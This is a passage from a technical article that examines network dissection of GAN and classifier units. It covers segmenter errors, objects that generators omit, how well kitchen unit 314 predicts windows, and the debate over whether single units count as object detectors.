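For units labeled by both people and dissection, raters accepted the dissection label in 149 of 154 cases (97%). They accepted all 201 human labels. This is good evidence that a confident label usually describes the highlighted regions, at least for units that people find easy to describe. But those 149 units are only 29% of the layer. Workers did not agree on a word for 311 units, and it is unclear from the study how many of these had a confident dissection label or whether those labels were accurate. A count of matching units over a whole layer may therefore include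 many labels that nobody has checked.

In 50 cases, the workers' label differed from the segmenter's. Bau and colleagues describe most of these as slight shifts in specificity, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". Their third example, "curtain" for "window", substitutes a different object, and a unit that matches curtains would predict windows only as well as curtains do. The raters' approval does not resolve this problem, because either word fits a region that contains a window with curtains.

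The raters rejected five labels because they judged each unit by its top 20 pictures, while dissection used 1,000. One unit looks like a sofa detector in its top 20 pictures, where it mostly highlights sofas and only a few ceilings. Over the full 1,000 pictures, most of the regions that pass the threshold are ceilings, so dissection labels the unit "ceiling". Both labels are partly right, since "sofa" fits the unit's strongest activations and "ceiling" fits its more usual ones. This mismatch is a reason to distrust galleries of top pictures, the most common way to show what a unit does.

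Dissection also failed to confidently label 47 of the 201 units on which workers agreed. Unit 11, for instance, is consistently active on white letterbox stripes at the top and bottom of the picture. People recognize the stripes immediately, but the segmenter has no class for them. Bau and colleagues attribute some of the other failures to missing classes as well, and expect segmenters with more classes to label more of these units.

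### What the segmenter gets wrong

The segmenter has other limits besides missing classes. The studies of generators use Unified Perceptual Parsing, a network trained on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which people have outlined the objects. In 2020, Bau and colleagues reported its mean IoU as 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. The object figure is low partly because it averages over hundreds of classes, many of them rare. The segmenter probably does better on common objects such as windows and sofas, but the paper has no separate figures for them.

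Segmentation errors can lower the score of even a perfect unit. If a unit were active on exactly the pixels that show windows, its IoU would equal the segmenter's IoU for windows. Errors can also raise a score if a unit is active on the same things that the segmenter mistakes for windows.

The segmenter was trained on real photographs, so it can also mislabel generated pictures. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues dissected a WGAN-GP (an earlier kind of GAN) that produced distorted bedrooms. The segmenter mistakenly found sky, ground and buildings in these pictures, so some units received those labels. The labels reflected the segmenter's errors rather than anything the generator had learned.

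To remove such labels, Bau and colleagues looked for units associated with unrealistic pictures. For each unit, they generated 200,000 pictures, kept the 10,000 on which the unit was most active, and compared them with 50,000 real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ. Ignoring every unit with an FID of 55 or more removed the labels for sky, ground and buildings. The filter is rough, however. People who looked through 512 units of a better generator linked 20 to visible flaws, but only 10 of these were among the 20 units with the highest FID. The right cut-off also differs between generators. The kitchen generator's pictures are much more realistic than the WGAN-GP's, so this kind of error should be rarer there, but a picture that is realistic overall can still contain a smudge that the segmenter mistakes for an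 object.

### Objects that generators leave out

Some classes have no matching unit because the generator rarely produces them. If an object never appears, its overlap with every unit is zero. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured which objects go missing by segmenting 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs and comparing the total pixels in each object class.

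| Generator | Objects it draws too little |
|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, churches | People, cars, fences |
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several types of furniture |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| StyleGAN, bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people |

To sum up the differences in one number, they defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

$$\text{FSD} = \lVert\mu_g - \mu_t\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right).$$

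Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ list the average number of pixels per class in generated pictures and training photographs. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how the pixel counts vary from picture to picture and how the classes vary together. The distance is 0 if both sets have the same averages and covariances. Among the bedroom generators, WGAN-GP had a distance of 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN, a later design, 22.6. StyleGAN matched the training photographs in the amounts of beds, curtains and cushions, which WGAN-GP had got wrong, but still generated too few people.

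Pixel totals alone can't show whether the generator omits a person or draws one so badly that the segmenter fails to recognize it. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs and searched for the closest picture that the generator could make. Searching over the random vector $\mathbf{z}$ worked poorly in a network this deep, so they searched over the activations $\mathbf{r}$ of an intermediate layer instead:

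$$\mathbf{r}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{r}}\ \ell\big(f(\mathbf{r}), \mathbf{x}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the photograph, $f$ is the rest of the generator and $\ell$ measures how different two pictures are. The full generator can't draw anything that its later layers can't draw, so an object that is missing from the best possible reconstruction is out of reach for the whole network.

In the reconstructions, large human figures and fences were missing, and the generator had filled in the scene as if they had never been there. This suggests that the pixel totals are low because the generator omits these objects, not because it draws them badly. This conclusion depends on the search finding the best reconstruction. When the photograph was replaced by one of the generator's own pictures, which the generator can reproduce exactly, the search recovered it with an accuracy above 99%. A failed search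 is therefore an unlikely explanation for the missing people, but it remains possible because real photographs are harder to match than generated pictures.

Rarity in the training photographs does not explain the omissions. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator omits people, and Bau and colleagues leave the reason open. In the thesis, Bau describes the classes omitted from churches, which are people, vehicles and signs with text, as visually complicated. The lack of people in one generator's pictures does not mean that another generator will lack units for them. The conference-room generator has units for heads and bodies, and the thesis lists a person class among the kitchen generator's matches.

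## Using one unit to predict whether an image contains a window

Unit 314 of the kitchen generator activates in areas that overlap with windows, but this overlap doesn't measure how well the unit predicts whether an image contains a window. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used only the unit's peak activation to predict whether each generated kitchen would have a large window, and were right for 78.2% of the images.

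### The experiment

Bau and colleagues used 1,600 pictures from the kitchen generator. In 800 of them, the reference segmenter found windows larger than 5% of the image area, and in the other 800 it did not. They recorded the unit's peak activation for each picture and predicted a large window whenever the peak was above 8.03.

Five percent of a 256×256 picture is about 3,280 pixels, the area of a square 57 pixels wide. On the 16×16 grid of layer5, that is about 13 of the 256 cells. A single cell above 8.03 is enough for a "yes" prediction, whether or not it lies inside the window. The comparison group consists of kitchens without a *large* window, so a kitchen whose window covers 4.9% of the picture counts as a "no".

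The peaks were clearly higher on average in the kitchens with large windows, but the two distributions overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some images. An accuracy of 78.2% means about 1,251 correct predictions and 349 wrong ones. Random guessing would get about 800 wrong. Because the two groups are the same size, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and informedness is 2 × 0.782 − 1 = 0.564.

In the main text of the preprint, Bau and colleagues do not explain how they chose the threshold of 8.03 or whether they measured its accuracy on new images. They write that a simple threshold "can achieve" this accuracy, which suggests they looked for the threshold that worked best. If they did so using the same 1,600 images on which they measured accuracy, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high.

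The measured balanced accuracy can't be much too high, because Bau and colleagues had only one number to fit, the threshold. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a measured distribution can be from the true one at every threshold at once. The formula for this margin is the same as for a measured IoU, with $m$ replaced by the number of pictures in a group. With 800 pictures in each group and 95% confidence for both groups together, the margin is 5.2 percentage points. So even if Bau and colleagues picked the best threshold on the test pictures, the balanced accuracy on new kitchens should be at least 73%. If they fixed the threshold beforehand, only ordinary sampling error remains, about 2 points either way.

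The choice of unit could also raise the figure a little. Layer5 has several window units, and Bau and colleagues report this test for only one of them, unit 314. If they chose it because it did best, its score is partly due to luck.

A baseline from other units would be more useful than a tighter margin of error. A large window changes the light in a kitchen and leaves less room for cabinets, so many units that don't specifically detect windows probably still predict them better than chance. If an ordinary layer5 unit with its own best threshold reached 65%, 78.2% would be much less impressive than if it reached 52%. The main text has no such comparison. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) state on the study's project page, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, that the posted code contains the analysis needed to reproduce the results, so readers should be able to compute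 a baseline from it.

### When fewer kitchens have large windows

Precision depends on how common the object is, and Bau and colleagues chose the test pictures so that half had large windows.

Suppose that one generated kitchen in five has a large window, and that the unit's miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 21.8%. Neither assumption comes from the study. Of 1,000 kitchens, 200 have a large window. The unit exceeds its threshold, flagging the image, for 156 of these and for 174 of the other 800. Of the 330 flagged kitchens, 156 (47%) have a large window.

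The chance that an image contains a large window is 20% overall, 47% when the unit is active, and about 7% when it is inactive.

The result also depends on how the 349 errors divide into misses and false alarms, which the main text doesn't give. An informedness of 0.564 means only that the hit rate is 56.4 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. The table shows four of the many combinations that fit.

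| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses among 800 | False alarms among 800 | Flagged kitchens with a large window, if one in five has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0% | 3.6% | 320 | 29 | 81% |
| 70.0% | 13.6% | 240 | 109 | 56% |
| 78.2% | 21.8% | 174 | 174 | 47% |
| 90.0% | 33.6% | 80 | 269 | 40% |

The paper would report all four as "78.2% accuracy". A unit like the one in the top row would flag windows sparingly and usually be right. One like the bottom row would catch nearly every large window, but most of its flags would be false alarms. Bau and colleagues remark that the generator often draws large windows without activating unit 314, which makes the bottom row less likely, but "often" is too vague to choose among the other three.

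### An airplane unit in a classifier

Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on unit 150, in the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier VGG-16. The classifier learned from photographs labeled by type of scene, such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway". It had no labels for airplanes, and not every photograph in those categories contains one. They tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, two of which are airplanes ("airliner" and "warplane"). A threshold of 23.4 on the unit's peak activation separated these two classes from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (an informedness of 0.712).

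Detecting an airplane in ImageNet photographs is easier than detecting a window in a kitchen, so this comparison doesn't show that classifiers have better object units than generators. Each ImageNet photograph focuses on one main object, so an airplane usually fills much of the frame, while a kitchen window may take up a twentieth of the picture, behind a row of cabinets. The negative examples are also easier. Most show things such as animals, tools or food in settings where airplanes rarely appear, so a unit that responded partly to runways and open sky would still reject them correctly, whereas unit 314 has to distinguish kitchens with windows from kitchens without them.

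In another respect, the test of unit 150 was harder. ImageNet's photographs and classes were different from those in training, whereas the pictures for unit 314 came from the generator that contains the unit. ImageNet's labels also record the main object of each photograph, while the kitchen labels come from a segmentation model and a 5% cut-off, so some of the 349 errors may be errors in the labels.

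A miss also means something different in a generator because the activations come before the image. When unit 314 is inactive and a window still appears, the later layers produced the window from the other activations in layer5.

Base rates matter even more for the airplane unit. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 14.4% and every class had the same number of photographs, only about one flagged photograph in 85 would show an airplane. The balanced accuracy of 85.6% does not reflect this. Other measures can give quite different impressions of the same unit, as Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found for the classifier AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*.

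### Large windows drawn while unit 314 is inactive

Bau and colleagues show two kitchens with large windows in which unit 314 did not activate, and they describe such pictures as frequent. At a threshold of 8.03, the unit's accuracy implies a miss rate of at most 43.6%, which it would reach only if it had no false positives.

The counterexamples show that the generator can draw a large window without strong activity in unit 314, but not how it does so. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units could synthesize windows, and there are at least four other possible explanations.

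Other units draw the window, and layer5 certainly has candidates. In a chart of one layer of the kitchen generator, Bau lists five window classes that have matching units: the whole window and its top, bottom, left and right halves. Dissection gives each unit only one label, so at least five units in that layer match windows or halves of windows. Windows also depend on groups of units in other generators. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* describes a conference room experiment in which forcing a small set of units to zero erased most of the window pixels.

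*Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (2024) provides some further support by comparing two ways of painting objects into generated images. Painting with a selected set of units works only in some contexts, while copying the values of all units can place a structure anywhere. The units left out of the selected set therefore affect whether an object appears, even if none of them is labeled with that object.

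Other window units can explain the counterexamples only if some of them are active in the kitchens where unit 314 is not. If all the window units tend to be active and inactive together, the others will be inactive in those kitchens too. Bau and colleagues do not report their activations there. The presence of other window units is still the most plausible of the five explanations, because nothing requires a generator to route every window through one channel.

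**Unit 314 covers only a part or a type of window.** Unit 314 may be one of the generator's many units that match parts of objects. The course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) give the bottoms of windows as an example.

A preference for parts of windows would not by itself explain many misses. Every window the segmenter finds has a left half and a top half, so a unit that was reliably active on either one would still peak above the threshold whenever there was a window, even though its active region would be small. For the preference to cause misses, the unit must depend on something that only some windows have, such as a visible frame on the left, which is missing when a cabinet or the edge of the picture cuts the window off.

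Misses would have a more direct explanation if unit 314 were active only for certain types of window. It might, for example, be active for bright windows above a sink and inactive for dark or curtained ones. But Bau and colleagues found that oven and chair units in the same network are associated with a wide range of styles, colors and shapes, so such a narrow window unit would be somewhat unusual. A simple way to check is to sort the large windows into hits and misses and compare their size, position, brightness and surroundings. The main text contains no such comparison, and two counterexamples are too few to show a pattern.

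**A unit in another layer might encode the window.** Information about every window has to pass through layer5, but layer5 might have no single unit that encodes some windows. A later layer could then combine several less specific units into one that does. For instance, a layer5 unit for bright rectangles and another for recesses in walls might jointly produce a window unit in layer6.

Layer5 has the widest variety of object and part units, but it may not be the best layer for windows. Repeating the prediction test with the best window unit from each layer could settle this. The study's code already covers most of the preparation with a script, *dissect_all.sh*, that runs the dissection on layers 1 to 14 of the kitchen generator. If a unit in another layer predicted large windows with 90% accuracy, the layer5 unit's misses would reflect the choice of layer more than a general limit of single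 units.

**The segmenter is wrong.** Some of the 800 "large windows" may be paintings, glass cabinet doors or blurs that the segmenter mistook for windows. Let $\alpha$ be the share of pictures in the large-window group that really have no large window, and $\beta$ the share in the other group that really have one. If these mistakes are unrelated to the unit's activation, then

$$J_{\text{measured}} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, J_{\text{true}},$$

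where $J$ is informedness. The formula follows from treating each group as a mixture of correctly and wrongly labeled pictures. With 5% wrong labels in each group, the true informedness would be 0.564/0.9 = 0.63, and the balanced accuracy 81% instead of 78%. To bring unit 314 up to the level of the airplane unit, about 10% of the labels would have to be wrong. For the unit to be perfect, the share would have to be 21.8%, which means that the segmenter was wrong in every case where it disagreed with the unit.

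Segmentation errors probably account for some of the misses but not most of them. A segmentation error rate near 5% is plausible, especially because a small error in measuring a window's size can move it across the 5% area threshold. A rate above 20% is hard to believe because, although the segmenter has a low mean IoU on objects, noticing a large window is much easier than outlining a rare object. Segmentation errors also can't explain the two counterexamples if those pictures really show windows, as Bau and colleagues say.

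People could settle this by labeling a sample of the kitchen images by eye. The sample would need to include images on which the unit and the segmenter agree as well as those on which they disagree. Correcting only the disagreements could raise the unit's score but never lower it, because it would miss cases where both were wrong.

The peak loses information, because a unit can be active and still miss the threshold. A large window covers at least 13 cells of the feature map. If the unit had a value of 6 in all of them, its peak would be 6 and the test would count a miss, even though its total activity over the window would be far greater than that of a single cell at 9. Adding up the activations, or averaging the ten highest, would detect such a window.

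If the activations were recorded before pixelwise normalization divides them by the root mean square, a larger activation can send a weaker signal to the next layer. For example, an activation of 6 in a cell where the root mean square is 1 stays at 6, but an activation of 9 in a cell where it is 3 becomes 3. A threshold between 6 and 9 would accept only the second.

This explanation is easy to test, because the feature maps stay the same and only the score changes. It might account for the borderline cases, where the peak is just under 8.03, but it can't account for windows where the unit's activation is close to zero everywhere.

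### False alarms

The unit also passes its threshold in some kitchens where the segmenter finds no large window, but some of these may have a small one. A peak of 9 over a window that covers 3% of the picture counts as a false alarm only because of how Bau and colleagues defined the two groups. They could leave out kitchens with small windows and repeat the test against kitchens with none. If the accuracy rose sharply, unit 314 would be a better predictor of windows than of large windows.

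Taking a maximum over 256 cells also invites false alarms. Imagine a unit that in windowless kitchens passes its threshold in only one cell out of every thousand. If the cells were independent, the chance that at least one cell in a picture passes would be

$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 23\%,$$

which is slightly more than the false-alarm rate of 21.8% in the illustration above. Neighboring cells are not independent, so the real figure would be lower for the same rate per cell. Still, a unit can be very quiet across windowless kitchens and have a substantial false-alarm rate. A rule that required three neighboring cells above the threshold would remove many stray activations, at the cost of missing some narrow windows.

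Other false alarms may arise because the unit responds to more than windows, which the 4% IoU cut-off allows. It may respond to objects that resemble windows in some way, such as glass doors, pictures on the wall and lit range hoods, or it could have a second, unrelated role. If the unit's activation peaked on the same kind of object in most false alarms, that object would be the likely cause.

A unit that seems to detect windows may instead respond to brightness. In *An Analysis of "GAN Dissection"*, a student project, Gurnani and Wu tried to find window units in church and conference-room generators. For each generator, they selected windows by hand in 50 random images, noted the most active units, and kept the ten that came up most often. They then forced these units on in new images. They reported that something like a window appeared in two of ten churches and six of ten conference rooms,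 though in the conference rooms it was sometimes only a patch of bright light or a white canvas. They suspect the units are tied to the brightness of windows rather than their structure. The same method did worse with chairs, producing parts of chairs in three of ten dining rooms and no chairs in ten restaurants.

The project is weak evidence about unit 314 because it used other generators, judged the results by eye and had no control set of units. The selection method also favors units whose activations are large everywhere, since units have different scales, and these units may have nothing to do with windows. But the suspicion is reasonable and easy to check by comparing unit 314's peaks in bright kitchens without windows, such as those with white cabinets and strong lamps, with its peaks in kitchens with dark windows.

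Windows that the segmenter overlooks add to the false alarms too, and the formula for $J_{\text{measured}}$ already includes these cases through $\beta$.

One cause of false alarms has no counterpart in a classifier. Unit 314 might start generating a window that never appears in the image because later layers suppress it, just as they suppress doors when someone activates door units in the sky. To detect this, one would have to follow the activity through the later layers and see whether their window units become active and then fade.

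### Combining window units and switching them off

One way to test whether other units fill in for unit 314 is to predict a window if any of the window units is active. This rule will reduce the misses, but fewer misses alone would not show that the other units fill in for it, because the rule can also add false alarms. For example, suppose two units each have a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 21.8%, with independent errors. Predicting a window when either unit is active lowers the miss rate to 4.8% but raises the false-alarm rate to 38.8%, so informedness stays at 0.564.

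If three such units made independent errors, a majority vote would raise balanced accuracy to 87.8%, because the vote is wrong only when at least two units are. Real window units share some of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. A linear read-out, which fits a weight to each unit, could do better than a vote, provided the weights are fitted on one set of kitchens and tested on another.

A more direct test compares kitchens with and without large windows, using only images in which unit 314 is inactive. If the other window units are much more active in the kitchens with windows, they carry the information that unit 314 lacks. If they are equally inactive in both groups, the information must be in units without a window label, and a small group of window units cannot account for these images.

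Even a perfect prediction from the other units would not establish that they draw the windows. Ablation could, and the counterexamples are a good place to use it:

- Force unit 314 to zero in a counterexample. If the window disappears, the unit was contributing after all, and the fault lies with the threshold or the peak score.
- If the window stays, force the other window units to zero at its position. If it now disappears, those units were responsible for it.
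- If it survives both steps, the generator draws this window with units that dissection did not label as window units.

Unit 314 could also be forced to zero in the hits, the kitchens with windows where it is strongly active. If this removed most of the windows, the unit would be necessary for them but irrelevant to the windows in the counterexamples. Different window units would then produce windows of different types or in different positions. If the windows hardly changed, either other units can produce them without unit 314, or it is merely active alongside the units that do.

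Bau and colleagues removed single units from the scene classifier, but in their generator experiments they removed or activated units in sets. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) compares the effect of ablating 20 window units at a time in generators for five types of scene. Such a test can show that windows depend on the set, but not how much any one unit contributes. Nobody appears to have published an ablation of unit 314 alone, or a test of the other window units in the kitchens where unit 314 is inactive. The code, the trained generator and the data are public, so anyone could run both experiments.

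## How selective a unit must be to count as an object detector

Whether an accuracy of 78.2% makes unit 314 a window detector depends on the definition of "detector". Researchers have applied several standards to units in neural networks, and the same unit can meet one almost perfectly and fail another.

The strictest standard comes from neuroscience. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. The counterpart in an artificial network is a localist unit, whose activation $a$ is higher on every image of a class $A$ than on any other image:

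$$\min_{x \in A} a(x) > \max_{x \notin A} a(x).$$

Nobody can fully check whether a neuron in a brain responds to only one kind of thing. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) gives the example of a neuron that responded selectively to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown the patient only about 100 images, and other researchers later estimated that 50 to 150 other images would also activate the neuron. Researchers can test a classifier's unit on every image in a dataset, but a generator has no fixed dataset. Generating more kitchens can only make the standard harder to meet, because a window unit fails if its activation peaks high in even one kitchen without a window.

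In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) searched TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, for grandmother cells, in this case neurons tied to a single group of medical diagnoses. Their selectivity score is 1 if a neuron is associated with only one concept. The highest score was 0.73, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cells.

A less strict standard requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so the hit rate and precision must both be above 50%.

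In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou and colleagues judged each unit only by the 60 images that activated it most. They kept a unit if more than three quarters of these images fitted the name that workers had given it, as about 60% of the units in each layer did. A lamp unit passed with 84% precision, while a pool-table unit failed with 70%.

The 4% IoU cut-off used in dissection is usually the easiest standard to meet, but it doesn't always select the better predictor. Zhou and colleagues also tested their units on photographs with outlined objects and reported average precision, which summarizes precision over all hit rates. The cut-off would accept a wardrobe unit with an IoU of 4.2% and an average precision of 12.7%, but reject a billiard-table unit with an IoU of 3.2% and an average precision of 42.6%.

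### The argument against object detectors

Gale and colleagues compared such measures on the image classifier AlexNet and concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their argument has four steps:

1. An object detector should rarely miss the object and rarely be active without it.
2. The popular measures do not check this, because they use only the strongest images or compare averages.
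3. Measured over all images, even the most selective units often miss the object, are often active without it, or both.
4. These units are therefore not object detectors.

None of the 5,210 units tested in AlexNet's last three hidden layers was localist. The test used 721,536 ImageNet photographs, all of which the network had classified correctly.

The main example is unit 1199 of layer fc6, which prefers monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 98%. But 1,241 of the photographs show monarchs, and the unit's activation on them ranges from 95 down to exactly 0 for 72 of them. AlexNet still classified those 72 correctly, so it must have used other units, much as the kitchen generator produces some windows without unit 314.

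Gale and colleagues also point out that only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs, or 5%, are above the threshold that selects the top 60 images. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because at most 60 monarchs can be among the top 60 images, so even a perfect localist unit would score 5%.

Recall at perfect precision is more informative. It is the share of a class that activates the unit more strongly than every image outside the class, and a localist unit would score 100%. The best score in AlexNet was 8%, for another monarch unit, in layer fc7. However, a single image among 720,000 can sharply lower this score, and that image may not be a real error, since a photograph labeled as a flower might also show a monarch. Gale and colleagues therefore also measured recall at 95% precision, which allows a few such images, and found a similar pattern.

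### What averages and top images leave out

The second step of the argument is largely right. Oikarinen and colleagues say that perhaps the most common way to evaluate a unit's label is to show people the images that activate the unit most strongly, and this measure failed their extra-labels test completely.

Averages have a different weakness. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined a class selectivity index,

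$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}},$$

where $\mu_A$ is a unit's mean activation on its preferred class and $\mu_{\neg A}$ its mean on all other classes. A unit that is active on one monarch in ten and on nothing else has a selectivity of 1, although it misses 90% of monarchs.

A unit can also have a high selectivity index despite many false alarms. Unit 1199 has a selectivity of 0.92 and a mean activation of 39.2 on monarchs, which implies a mean of about 1.6 on everything else. That mean is low because the unit's activation is 0 on about 597,000 images, but the unit is active on more than 120,000 others, nearly all of them without a monarch. In layer fc7, about two thirds of the units tested (1,487 of 2,239) had a selectivity above 0.9, so a score that high is too common to distinguish detectors from other units.

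Researchers still define selective units by their average responses. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* counts a unit as face-selective if it responds significantly more to faces than to every other category ($t > 7$), and then checks the selected units on new images. A high $t$ shows that a difference is real, but the difference may still be small. With 1,000 images in each of two categories and normally distributed activations, a unit can reach $t = 7$ even if its best threshold has a balanced accuracy of only 56%.

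The objection to dissection should be that its IoU cut-off is too low, since IoU itself counts both missed and stray pixels. Gale and colleagues took the units with the highest IoU for buses in three networks and tested them on ImageNet, which has three classes of bus.

| Network and training images | Mean activation on buses | Mean activation on other images | Precision among the 60 strongest images |
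|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0% |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27% |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53% |

On average, all three units are more active on buses, but none reaches a precision of 75%. The first has no buses among the images that activate it most strongly, even though dissection had chosen it as the network's best bus unit. These results are good evidence that a dissection label can make a unit seem much more specific than it is.

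For most AlexNet units, Gale and colleagues considered only the 1,000 classes that the network learned to name. Zhou and colleagues' workers could choose any description, including "legs". A unit active on every dog's face would satisfy them but score poorly in a test that treats each breed as a separate class. Gale and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against detectors for AlexNet's output classes than against detectors for parts or broader categories.

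Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers synthetic images designed to activate each unit as strongly as possible. At least 80% of the volunteers saw an object in the images for 59.3% of the output units, but for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in fc6. This suggests that few hidden units represent a recognizable object of any kind, though the method again covers only the strongest activations.

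### Why nearly all the flagged images are wrong

Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate above 99% for both unit 1199 and unit 3290, the monarch unit with the highest informedness (0.91). They use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of flagged images that do not show a monarch, which is one minus precision. The usual false-alarm rate, the share of non-monarch images that the unit flags, must be far lower.

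Since the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, an informedness of 0.91 means that unit 3290 flags at most 9% of the images without monarchs. Unit 1199, with an informedness of 0.82, flags at most about 12% of them. This limit is below 18% because the unit has zero activation on 72 monarchs, which keeps its hit rate below 94.2% at any threshold above zero.

Most of the images that unit 3290 flags are not monarchs, because the test has 580 other photographs for each monarch. If the unit had a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, it would flag 1,241 monarchs and about 64,800 other images, and 98% of its flags would be wrong. That is the highest share possible with an informedness of 0.91, so the published "over 99%" doesn't quite fit the other published numbers.

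A much better unit would also look bad by this measure. With a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, 85% of the images it flagged would still be false alarms. Hits would outnumber false alarms only if the false-alarm rate were below 0.17%.

In a sample with equal numbers of monarch images and other images, at least 91% of the images that unit 3290 flags would be monarchs. Its balanced accuracy is 95.5%, compared with 85.6% for the airplane unit in VGG-16 and 78.2% for unit 314. Gale and colleagues do not call unit 3290 a detector, even though it separates its class better than the other two units do. This comparison is limited, however, because the three tests differ in difficulty and unit 3290 is the best of thousands.

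The low precision does show that one hidden unit does not recognize the class by itself. AlexNet has to tell monarchs from 999 other classes, and it classified every image in this test correctly. If 98% of the images that activate a unit above its best threshold do not show monarchs, the later layers must combine that unit with many others to make the decision. The unit still carries a lot of information about the class, as its informedness of 0.91 shows.

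### Partly selective units can still matter

A unit that fails every strict standard of selectivity might still be important to the network. Researchers have tested this in classifiers by ablation, which means setting a unit's output to zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes and left open whether the result applies to features such as windows.

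Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing one bed unit from an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class.

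The two findings are compatible, because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers average accuracy by only 0.06 points. Picking the worst-hit class exaggerates the typical effect, especially with only 200 test images per class, but chance is very unlikely to produce a 50-point drop. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units caused a larger loss in the worst-hit class.

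Small groups of units have larger effects. Bau and colleagues measured how well VGG-16 could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes. Removing the four most important units of the last convolutional layer, which match snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, and keeping *only* those 20 in the layer gave 77.7%. This can happen even if none of the four units is a ski-resort detector, since many other scenes have snow or trees. Networks for sound can show a similar effect. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), removing class-specific neurons affected classification more than removing random ones.

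Ablation cannot establish whether a network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that it tests only a network that has already learned to use the unit, and that a duplicate elsewhere can hide the unit's importance. They changed the training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \; - \; \alpha\,\overline{SI}.$$

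The first term is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, and $\overline{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it.

Discouraging selectivity made ResNet18 over 2% more accurate on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In a second network, selectivity could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network tested worse. The selectivity had not merely moved into combinations of units, since it had mostly disappeared from those too.

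So classifiers can work without highly class-selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that the class selectivity of single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a network that can be trained without such units may still rely on them when it has them, as the bed and waterfall units show. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that class selectivity is important for learning early in ordinary training, even if a finished network depends on it less.

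### Applying the standards to unit 314

Gale and colleagues wrote that units in GANs still needed testing. Nobody appears to have published such a test since, but the available figures for unit 314 are enough to determine whether it meets some of the standards.

| Standard | AlexNet unit 1199, monarchs | Kitchen unit 314, large windows |
|---|---|---|
| Every image of the class above every other | Fails | Fails |
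| More hits than misses and than false alarms | Fails at both published thresholds | Passes when half the kitchens have large windows |
| Precision above 75% among the 60 strongest images | Passes, with 98% | Not published |
| IoU above 4% | Does not apply, since the unit has no feature map | Passes |

Unit 314 passes the second standard however its 349 errors are split between misses and false alarms, because it has at least 451 hits among the 800 kitchens with large windows. It might not pass if fewer of the kitchens had large windows. If one in five did, hits would outnumber false alarms only if the false-alarm rate were below 18.8%.

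The precision among the 60 strongest images is probably above 75% in the balanced sample, because precision is already between 70% and 100% at the published threshold and usually rises as the threshold does. Anyone with the original data could check this in minutes, but precision doesn't measure how often the unit misses the object.

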